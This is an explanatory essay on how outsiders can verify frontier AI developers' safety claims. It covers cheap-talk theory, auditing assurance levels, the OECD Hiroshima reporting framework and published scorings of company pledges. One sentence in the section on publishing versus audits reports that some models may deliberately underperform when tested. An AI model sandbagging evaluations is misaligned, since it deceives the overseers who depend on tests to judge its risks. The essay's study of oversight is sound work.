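All of this assumed that companies tell the truth. If no one can check their claims, a company of quality 5 can claim 100 as easily as a company of quality 100 can. Every company therefore claims 100, so readers learn nothing and value each company at 50. A company at 90 gets no credit for the work it did to get there, and its managers have one less reason to pay for more. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a job interview, where every applicant who is asked whether they are a good worker will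 say yes. Economists call such statements "cheap talk", and they call an outcome in which listeners rightly ignore them "babbling".

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker will then report only a range containing the truth, and that listeners do better as the two sides' interests become more alike. Suppose Norvane wants a government testing institute to think it is 10 points safer than it is, but no more, because it also wants the institute's help in finding faults. In the simple version of the model used in the lecture, the most Norvane can credibly convey is whether its safety is above or below 30 out of 100. The institute then assumes the midpoint of that range, 65 or 15. If Norvane's true safety is exactly 30, it would like the institute to believe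 40. Both answers miss that by 25, so it gains nothing by lying. If Norvane wanted to seem 25 points safer than it is, no message would be believable.

When a company uses a phrase such as "low risk" without giving anyone the means to check it, a more precise claim would therefore not necessarily be more informative, because the company could claim "93.7" as easily as "high". The model also suggests one reason a company may be franker in private with an institute that helps it fix problems than in public, where it wants the highest rating it can get.

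Grossman identified a way around the problem for qualities that are impractical to verify. A patient cannot check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because "best" is unclear. But a lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and only $1,000 for losing it has made a believable statement about the chance of winning, because both sides can observe the outcome even if the client could never judge the lawyer's skill. Norvane could similarly offer $1 million to anyone who gets past N4's biological safeguards, which would cost it little if the safeguards are strong and ruin it if they are weak. This works less well for catastrophes, because they are so rare that years without one reveal little, and no company could pay for the worst of them.

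### How much an auditor can conclude

An auditor who has examined Norvane's statement still has to tell readers how much to rely on the result. Accountants do this by stating a level of assurance. Reasonable assurance means the accountant has done enough work to give a positive opinion that the information is fairly stated. Limited assurance means the accountant has done less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the information is wrong.

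A full audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, and a review gives limited assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) uses the same two levels for other subjects, under standards such as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). According to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*, that revision sets out how the required work differs between the two levels. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that limited assurance provides less confidence but still makes information more credible. Even for limited assurance, the company must have reported against suitable criteria, such as a recognised reporting framework, and the accountant must expect to be able to get the evidence. A disclosure such as "We red-team our models before release" would meet neither condition.

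In a limited engagement on Norvane's 900 hours, the auditor might interview the head of testing and check that the twelve testers' totals add up. The auditor could then report having found no sign that the figure was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably match timesheets to transcripts and payments, and could then state that the figure was materially correct. Forged timesheets could go undetected in either case.

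Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model and whether practice matches its documents | There are no glaring problems in the system examined |
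| AAL-2, moderate (months at least) | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the cases examined |
| AAL-3, high (several years) | All models, training data and relevant staff; detailed records of computing use; safety decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There are no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and most concealment would have come to light |
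| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | All of this plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several separately chosen teams | That nobody has an unknown method of evasion or can break long-studied cryptography | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for the two lower levels differ in the same way as limited and reasonable assurance, although the scale has no level called "reasonable". At AAL-1, the auditors "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they "independently reproduced" the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not consider AAL-1 work an audit.

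An AAL-1 auditor could test N4 and might find that it answers far more than one of the 50 questions, but would largely have to accept Norvane's word that the May exercise took place as described. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat part of the exercise and might well discover test runs that Norvane had left out of its statement, since catching such selective reporting is one aim of that level. If Norvane had deliberately kept those runs out of its logs, an AAL-2 auditor would probably miss them. Detecting that deceit would require AAL-3, or AAL-4 if Norvane had also tampered with the monitoring.

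Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they knew of a few assessments that had reached AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are therefore more a research programme than a service developers can buy, and their costs are estimated without any completed audits to draw on.

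A high level also does not mean that a company is safe. An auditor with complete access might conclude with great confidence that Norvane's safeguards are terrible. It is also a mistake to extend confidence about one system to the rest of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". An auditor may find that N4 is well protected while Norvane's staff use a more capable model with no filters, or while the servers that hold N4 are so insecure that a thief could copy it and run it without the protections. Readers need to know both what the auditor examined and how closely.

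### Publish more, or let someone in?

Proposals for audits rest on the view that transparency alone cannot give people good reason to trust frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are rightly confidential, that the rest often need an expert to interpret them, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. They expect published information to become less adequate over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where no outsider can test them, and may publish less about risks as criminals and hostile states learn to exploit what they read. Some models may also deliberately perform worse when tested, which an outsider who sees only their answers would find hard to detect.

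Publishing a disclosure is cheap and lets many people check it. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at three universities, judged 16 companies on 30 questions each from documents the companies had published, without needing anyone's permission. An AAL-1 audit of a single system would probably have cost far more. If each reader has only a 2% chance of noticing a contradiction in a system card, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 200 readers working separately will notice it. The company also can't choose these readers, though it can often choose its auditor.

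That calculation works only if the contradiction is in the document. If Norvane left out three of its four test runs, 200 readers are no more likely to find them than one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which counted only what companies had published. A company could therefore lose a point for good work it kept private, and each company largely controlled its own score. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report publicly on what they have done. Both changes would make outside checking more effective, but companies would still supply the evidence.

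Outsiders can do considerably more with models whose parameters anyone can download. They can repeat the company's tests and invent harder ones, although they still cannot see what the company did before release or which results it discarded. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal mostly to models that companies keep on their own servers.

The case against relying on transparency alone is therefore convincing where the proof lies in private records, as it does for a test's result or the absence of other test runs. It is weaker for faults that readers can find in the published text, such as a contradiction, the absence of a promised result, or a lax criterion. Audits also need public disclosure. If an auditor examines Norvane in secret and the public sees only a favourable sentence, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the company. To judge whether the auditor deserves that trust,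 they need to know who paid, what the auditor asked to see, what Norvane refused, and what level of assurance the conclusion carries. Brundage and colleagues want most of this in a public version of the audit report, with sensitive details removed.

A company's refusal to provide evidence is especially informative. Under existing auditing standards, an auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Milgrom's sceptical customer similarly assumes the worst when a seller withholds information, but the auditor has the advantage of knowing exactly what the company declined to hand over.

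The public can check the release date in Norvane's statement and any announced change that would make the finding lapse, and can ask the auditor to confirm its part. Experts can debate whether two usable answers out of 50 is a sensible limit. But the 900 hours, the single usable answer and the absence of any other test run all depend on the company's internal records. Unless someone independent has examined those records, readers are taking Norvane's word for the facts that matter most.

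## What developers report under the Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closer than any other voluntary scheme to a common public record of how AI developers manage risk. Every participant answers the same questionnaire, and anyone can read the answers on an OECD website. On 30 November 2026 the OECD's register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The register lists each organisation's name and country, the reporting period and the publication date, but not whether anyone outside the organisation has confirmed the answers.

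### From questionnaire to publication

To take part, Norvane, the invented developer, must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that has since formed a partnership with the OECD), or that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. It then answers the questionnaire online. When the OECD piloted version 2.0, it estimated that this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can gather the information. That is enough time to summarise existing policies, but not to collect and check the evidence behind them.

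The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary data because it publishes every answer in full. Norvane can therefore report that outside experts tested its model, but it has nowhere to submit the transcripts of those tests. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting information, but the register doesn't show whether it ever has.

Norvane's attestation covers only what the company knows when it submits its answers. An error nobody there had noticed would not breach the attestation, and neither would an answer that became false a week later.

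OECD staff then check that Norvane is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD stated in the rules for the pilot that its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If Norvane claims to have a rigorous testing programme and links to a web page about it, the staff confirm only that there is an answer and that the page opens.

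The pilot's rules matched those the OECD had published for the first round. In the final version, the OECD kept its refusal to verify and worded it more broadly. The register's disclaimer states that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. Organisations are solely responsible for accuracy, and by submitting a report they confirm that they have the necessary internal authorisations. The disclaimer does not repeat the attestation or the grounds for removing an organisation. The OECD may well still apply both, since it left them unchanged between the first round and the pilot, but the disclaimer alone does not confirm this.

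Organisations that complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand" (from Hiroshima AI Process). Its emblem combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the form of a neural network. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* presents the brand as a commitment to "transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". But the register's disclaimer repeats that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, and adds that participation does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A customer who sees only the emblem could easily assume that someone had inspected the company.

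### Has anyone been delisted?

Under the rules for the first round and the pilot, the OECD may delist an organisation for any of four reasons:

- It is not based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It misses the deadline for a complementary submission that the OECD has requested.
- It has acted inconsistently with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

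Only the last of these concerns whether a report is true. Because the OECD does not verify answers, it would have to learn of a false one from someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a former employee. The rules do not specify how to file a complaint or who decides whether it is justified. If Norvane reported that it tests every model before release, and a newspaper then showed that it had released one untested, the OECD could delist the company but would not have to.

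The one-year rule is much easier to check, because the register gives dates. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than 12 months without publishing a new report: ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. The register still included all nine, as well as all 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues listed in January.

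The register therefore shows no sign that the OECD has ever delisted an organisation, but the OECD could remove one from the brand page and keep its old report in the archive. Keeping the report would be sensible, since it helps readers compare what a company promised with what it later did. Some of the nine may also be late. Five of them, including Amazon and SoftBank, pledged in May 2026 to report under version 2.0. When the OECD announced that version, it "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, whereas its earlier rules required them to.

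Delisting would be a mild punishment because the listing is free and certifies nothing. A frontier developer would probably lose much less by being delisted than it could gain from a false claim about a major model.

### What the first reports contain

Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft of the questionnaire in 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The first 19 reports appeared in spring 2025, and TELUS Digital's followed at the end of May. That September, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed these 20 reports. The OECD has since described this as an analysis of all 25 reports from the first round, but five of those, including Amazon's, appeared after the analysis was published.

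The main findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* are about how developers' practices vary. Larger technology companies reported more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Many organisations worked with academics and governments, but fewer worked with civil society. Larger firms were mostly still piloting watermarks and similar ways of marking AI-generated content.

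This is a useful account of what organisations claim to do. The OECD (2025) went further in the press release it issued with the analysis, which began by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The OECD had deliberately not checked the developers' claims, so the reports show only that developers make them.

Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, read 24 of the 25 reports and listed the length of each. The reports total 500 pages and range from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, with half at 17 pages or fewer. Length is a poor guide to how much a report reveals about advanced AI. Anthropic answered all 39 questions in ten pages, while Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea used 14 and MGOIT, a Romanian firm with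 fewer than ten employees, used 22. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, wrote 43 pages even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were "high-level and difficult to verify". One reason is that the answers rarely concerned a particular model. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details on specific models, and only one focused mainly on specific models. If Norvane reports that it red-teams its models, a reader can't tell from that whether it red-teamed N4 before release.

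About a third of the organisations linked extensively to other documents, some to add detail to their answers and others in place of an answer. A long system card can contain far more evidence than a paragraph in a questionnaire, and a company that maintains one set of documents is less likely to contradict itself. But the company can change the linked page after it submits the report. If Norvane links to its safety framework in 2025 and weakens the framework in 2026, its 2025 report will then lead to the weaker version, and a reader who compares the two years' reports would see no change. Linking to a dated copy would solve this. Bogen and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the report itself, even if the company has to copy it from another document.

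Most organisations' reports also did not clearly distinguish what they already did to govern AI from what they were piloting or intended to do. A statement such as "Norvane uses independent experts to evaluate its most capable models" could describe a three-year-old routine or a contract that Norvane hopes to sign next spring. An outsider who found no trace of the experts could not accuse Norvane of lying without knowing which the company meant.

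Finally, the reports contained few figures. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations, much as Norvane did in its original sentence, "we red-team our models before release", but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other evidence of whether the work had succeeded.

Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the companies best able to give detailed answers did not do so. Some developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) wrote at length about their governance but relied on their own published documents and remained vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that intense public scrutiny may make companies more careful about what they disclose. This is plausible but hard to test because they do not name the developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon,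 which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since moved to Amazon Web Services. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings.

The questions partly explain why the answers revealed so little. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer fully with a yes and a sentence about its policy. On privacy, for example, companies usually confirmed that they had policies but said little about how they removed personal details from training data. Bogen and colleagues also point out that the OECD designed the questionnaire to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how well they work. This is a fair defence of the companies but a weaker one of the framework, because the G7 had asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations apply the Code, which is impossible when answers don't separate plans from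 practice.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, each marked with the kinds of organisation it is meant for. Many now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. Question 2, for example, lists more than a dozen ways to find risks, including internal red-teaming, independent third-party red-teaming and automated monitoring after release.

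Tick-boxes make the reports much easier to compare and make omissions more informative. If a company didn't mention outside testers in 2025, the employee who wrote the report might not have thought of them. The 2026 form has a box for outside testers, so an employee who left it blank had seen the option and not ticked it.

A ticked box, however, reveals very little. Norvane could truthfully tick "independent third-party red teaming" even if the outside testers had tested only a model older than N4. The follow-up question, about whether any national AI safety or security institute took part, is better because an institute that had not taken part would know that a "yes" was false.

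Some of the open questions could also produce checkable answers. Question 1A covers the thresholds at which a company would consider a severe risk unreasonable, and refers to the Seoul commitments. Question 2A covers who can approve a release, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. If Norvane replied that its chief scientist must approve every release, a dated record or a candid employee could show whether that happened with N4.

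The OECD did less about figures and plans. Almost every question has a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, but it is for the names of metrics, not the results. Norvane could name a well-known test of dangerous biological knowledge and leave out N4's score. Only a few questions give companies a specific way to indicate that a measure is not yet in place. For example, they can tick "Not currently implemented" for controls on AI agents, and they can explain that a mechanism for telling users they are dealing with AI is planned or in testing, but they have no equivalent option for red-teaming.

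Reports can also be out of date by the time they appear. Organisations submitted the first 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, and the OECD published all of them on 2 October. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework in 2026, so a framework can change between a report's submission and its publication. However, 16 organisations have now reported in both years, so readers can for the first time look for changes in a company's answers. The new questions will make this harder, since an answer may differ only because the question changed.

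### Who reported and who did not

Nine of the 31 organisations were French, seven Japanese, six American and four Canadian. No French organisation had reported in 2025, when Japan had the most participants. France's increase coincided with its G7 presidency and the launch of version 2.0 in Paris, which suggests that government encouragement matters a great deal. Japan has also continued to promote the framework at home. A guide from its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains the purpose of each question and what an answer should include.

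Many participants, such as a freelance marketplace and a legal research company, are far from the frontier of AI. This fits the OECD's aim of involving organisations throughout the industry. The table shows which of the better-known model developers have filed reports.

| Developer | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed (10 pages) | Filed |
| OpenAI | Filed (30 pages) | Filed |
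| Google | Filed (28 pages) | Apparently filed |
| Microsoft | Filed (60 pages) | Filed |
| Amazon | Filed (23 pages) | Pledged to file, but has not |
| Cohere | Did not file | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Did not file | Pledged to file, but has not |
| Meta | Did not file | Has not filed |
| xAI | Did not file | Has not filed |

Of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, only five have filed under version 2.0. Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, as they promised in Seoul, but they are not among the five, so readers cannot compare their answers with OpenAI's. Allowing such comparisons was the main advantage of a common questionnaire.

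Some developers were not eligible to take part. Bogen and colleagues found that the rules excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. One is the United Arab Emirates, home of the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments. Chinese developers such as Zhipu.ai, another signatory, are also ineligible because China belongs to none of the three groups of countries that qualify.

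About 20 of the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May had reported by the end of November, and more may still do so. The OECD plans a full analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027. The original cut-off was 1 September 2026.

### What the new reports reveal about AI agents

The most detailed results so far from version 2.0 are about AI agents, which can plan and act with some autonomy, for example by sending emails or running code. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Some have only a few agents for internal research, while others have added agents to thousands of product releases.

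Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways to identify the risks of agents, and 16 described how their risk management covers agents from design to use. Only eight described assessments of the whole system around the model, including the tools and data an agent can reach, what it can remember and which other systems it can connect to. The whole system matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be able to delete a customer's files once it has the password. One business with fewer than ten employees reported examining each AI tool for what it could do "without human action".

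The difference between 20 and eight may partly reflect how organisations answered. They could report a specific practice by ticking a box, but had to describe a system-wide assessment in writing. Some of the other 18 may carry out such assessments without having described them, and some of the eight may have described assessments they only intend to carry out. At most a handful of the 26 are frontier developers, so the eight could include all of them or none.

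The questions about agents are still a clear improvement on the 2025 questionnaire, which would probably have produced 31 different accounts of "responsible AI" that researchers could not have turned into counts. Six organisations reported no specific way of identifying agents' risks, and researchers can now ask them why.

### Why companies take part

Taking part is voluntary, takes staff time and exposes a company to criticism. For *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, researchers at the University of Tokyo asked participants why they did it. They interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly Japanese companies along with four American ones, and then held a meeting with a wider group.

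According to the OECD, some organisations reported to signal to governments that they supported international norms, some to prepare for regulation, and others to reassure clients. Salesforce, which sells business software, makes the commercial case for reporting in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Organisations could pursue all of these aims without publishing especially revealing reports.

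Several participants said they were surprised by how much the questionnaire helped inside the company. Filling it in had clarified who was responsible for what and helped technical, legal and executive staff communicate. If nobody at Norvane can answer the question about who may approve a release, for example, the company has discovered a serious problem and may fix it before anyone outside reads the report. A questionnaire can therefore improve safety even if nobody can verify its answers.

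However, the Tokyo researchers spoke only to organisations that had chosen to report, which are more likely to have found reporting worthwhile. Companies that considered the questionnaire and decided against it could have given a very different account. There seem to be quite a few of these. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report.

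Bogen and colleagues tried to reach more people with a survey, which drew 110 responses from researchers, public-interest groups, policymakers and companies. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The respondents were not a random sample, because the study recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. People who follow AI governance closely enough to see such an invitation are probably more likely than others in the industry to know about the framework.

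Survey respondents who had filed a report were asked whether doing so had encouraged changes to their organisation's policies, but only 24 organisations had filed at the time. The study also combines the survey with interviews and a reading of the reports, so it is often unclear how many people held a particular view. Dated copies of a company's policies from before and after it reported would be stronger evidence than either the survey or the Tokyo interviews.

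### Why they object to rankings

The Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Participants strongly objected, arguing that this would penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part.

Careless scoring could discourage developers from disclosing specific results. Suppose Norvane reports that 3% of dangerous requests got past its safeguards, while a competitor writes only that its safeguards are "robust". A careless scorer might well rank the competitor first, and Norvane would then leave out the figure next year.

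But the people who objected were the ones whose reports would be ranked. Customers and the public might have answered differently. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose weaknesses, and that companies with strong practices gain little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell them apart from the rest. A scoring system could meet the objection about honesty by giving Norvane credit for publishing a figure, whatever it was. The score would then measure how open Norvane is, and people would need to avoid mistaking that for how safe it is.

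Governments and large customers could also encourage good reports by counting them in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. This would probably attract more participants, but it would also give companies more to gain from exaggerating, and the chance of detection would remain low. A government that rewarded reports this way would need to check at least some of the answers.

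### Which answers has anyone audited?

The OECD's analyses offer very little on this. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which covers the first 19 reports, notes that "some organisations" rely on third-party audits or panels of experts to validate how they manage risk, but it does not count or name them. It also groups audits with expert panels, which may only advise a company based on what the company tells them. And an audit of a company's risk management is not an audit of its Hiroshima report. For example, an auditor might have examined Norvane's security in 2023 but never seen its 2025 claims about red-teaming.

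Bogen and colleagues therefore recommended in January 2026 that reports state whether an independent party had audited any part of them and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which answers someone else had confirmed and which were supported only by the company's own statements.

Version 2.0 came out four months later and included several changes that the study had called for, such as more structured questions and a clearer distinction between developers and users of AI, but not this one. No question asks whether anyone has audited the company's answers. Version 2.0 does list independent auditors among the groups with which a company might share incident reports or work to reduce risks, and external testing and assurance among the kinds of evidence a company might require before a release. Companies can also indicate that they use standards such as ISO/IEC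 42001, an international AI management standard against which outside firms certify organisations, but they can tick that box even if they only use the standard as a guide.

The OECD could easily add a question about audits. Norvane might reply that an auditor had examined its answers on red-teaming and release decisions in May 2026, had given limited assurance on both, and had been unable to confirm how many hours the testers worked. This reply would take three lines and reveal no secrets. Small organisations, which cannot afford an audit, might look worse than large ones and stop reporting. The OECD could reduce that risk by asking only model developers, which version 2.0 already identifies. A developer that had commissioned no audit could answer "none", and its customers would know to ask for evidence before relying on the rest of the report.

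## Scores compiled from public documents

Companies that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire objected to having their reports ranked, but outsiders can still score what they publish. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published scores for how well companies followed 42 practices set out by the UK government. No company met more than 82% of them. Other researchers have since scored the White House pledges, the Seoul frameworks, and companies' transparency and safety in general. Readers can use these scores to compare developers that would not agree to an audit, but the scores rest mostly on documents the developers wrote themselves.

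### How a promise becomes a score

The scoring of the White House pledges by Wang and colleagues is the best example of the method because they published every score with their reasons. The companies made these pledges to one country's government, so they are not international principles. But nine of the 16 companies were also original Seoul signatories, and the two sets of promises cover many of the same subjects, such as outside testing and public reporting. The White House pledge to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) also has a counterpart in action 6 of the Hiroshima Code.

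The researchers split each of the eight commitments into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, 30 in total, each quoting the wording it comes from. For example, the seventh commitment, which is about "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", became four indicators.

A company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did both. The researchers developed many such criteria during the scoring, when they disagreed and realized that an indicator was ambiguous.

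The researchers collected the companies' blog posts, research papers, model cards and policies up to 31 December 2024. They also ran an AI search tool for each company and indicator, and read the pages it found. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A point means that the company's own documents describe the practice, and a zero means that the researchers found no adequate document. A company with a zero may have done nothing, not disclosed what it did, or disclosed it on a page that was hard to find on its website.

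Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the scores (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed and settled the other 117 scores, about seven per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two companies means very little.

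The same method would work on parts of the Hiroshima Code. Under action 3, a scorer could ask whether Norvane published a report on N4, whether the report describes the model's limitations, and whether it gives the results of red-teaming. Action 4, under which developers "work towards" sharing information, would be much harder to score.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with a similar White House pledge. They gave all 16 companies a point for joining an information-sharing forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with the government, because they required the information to be non-public and found no evidence that members shared any such information through the consortium. When a promise is vague, scorers have to decide what counts as keeping it, so a stricter team could give much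 lower scores based on the same documents.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may have helped, but its members are also large companies that have the resources to document what they do.

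All 16 companies reported what their main model could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received the point for reporting safety evaluations. The researchers attribute the universal reporting of capabilities to market forces, since a company that wants to sell a model has an incentive to describe its abilities.

Some of the high scores are almost uninformative. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies met its four indicators automatically because they made no models that produce audio or images. This added 13 percentage points to each of their totals, as much as Apple's entire score. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

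The security of model weights had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in a later passage. The whole difference comes from Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points for weight security, but the published grid of individual scores gives it all three. The grid is probably wrong, because the company scores described in the text support 17%, and the text also states that no company got full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Removing Palantir's three points would lower the overall average from 53.3% to 52.7%.

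Companies have a good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, since a detailed account could help a thief. But at least one company disclosed enough to meet each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could say more without revealing much that a thief could use.

The researchers also checked some companies' claims to have kept their pledges against the supporting documents. Meta claimed to have met the pledge on sharing information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but not for sharing, because they thought sharing had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find faults, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. In both cases, careful readers could show from public documents alone that the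 company had claimed too much.

The researchers were more generous when a company's conduct was mixed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, partly because the White House had never explained what "protecting children" required.

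### Counting and grading the Seoul frameworks

Scoring the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework takes only one indicator. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve signatories had published a framework at the latest count, in December 2025. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then, and six of the twenty had published no framework, including two of the later signatories, 01.AI and Minimax.

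The remaining two are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed neither among the twelve, but a scorer with more lenient criteria for what the documents must contain could have counted fourteen.

At least two of the six still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

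Counting frameworks does not distinguish thorough ones from weak ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise ("we will") than for a discretionary one ("we may consider").

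Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI describes its criteria as an aspirational benchmark that the industry may not yet be able to meet, so a better comparison is with a framework that combined the strongest provision any of the twelve companies had already written on each criterion. That framework would score 54%, three times the median.

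The gap between the combined framework's score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Companies could close much of it by copying one another. Even the best provisions together would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to define and measure an acceptable level of risk from these models.

Several of the lowest scores were for provisions that would help outsiders check a company. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. All twelve got 0% for letting outside testers write their reports without interference, because none promised to do so. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for promising annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic got 75% for promising a review, about once a year, of whether it had followed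 its procedures, but not of whether they worked.

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall with 24%. The study discloses this help and publishes more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a sceptical reader can check whether G42's marks were too generous.

Because SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, it can also show when a company weakens its promises. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. The version published in August said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at a substantial speedup in AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version replaced the example with a reference to "historical rates". Without a number, it is harder to show that a model has crossed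 the threshold.

Published documents are sufficient evidence of changes like these. A score based on them can establish what Google DeepMind's framework promises, but not whether the company does what it says. SaferAI acknowledges that it may underrate companies with strong practices and short documents, and overrate those that promise a lot and do little. Its grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% applies to the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since replaced several times.

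### Why transparency scores fell in 2025

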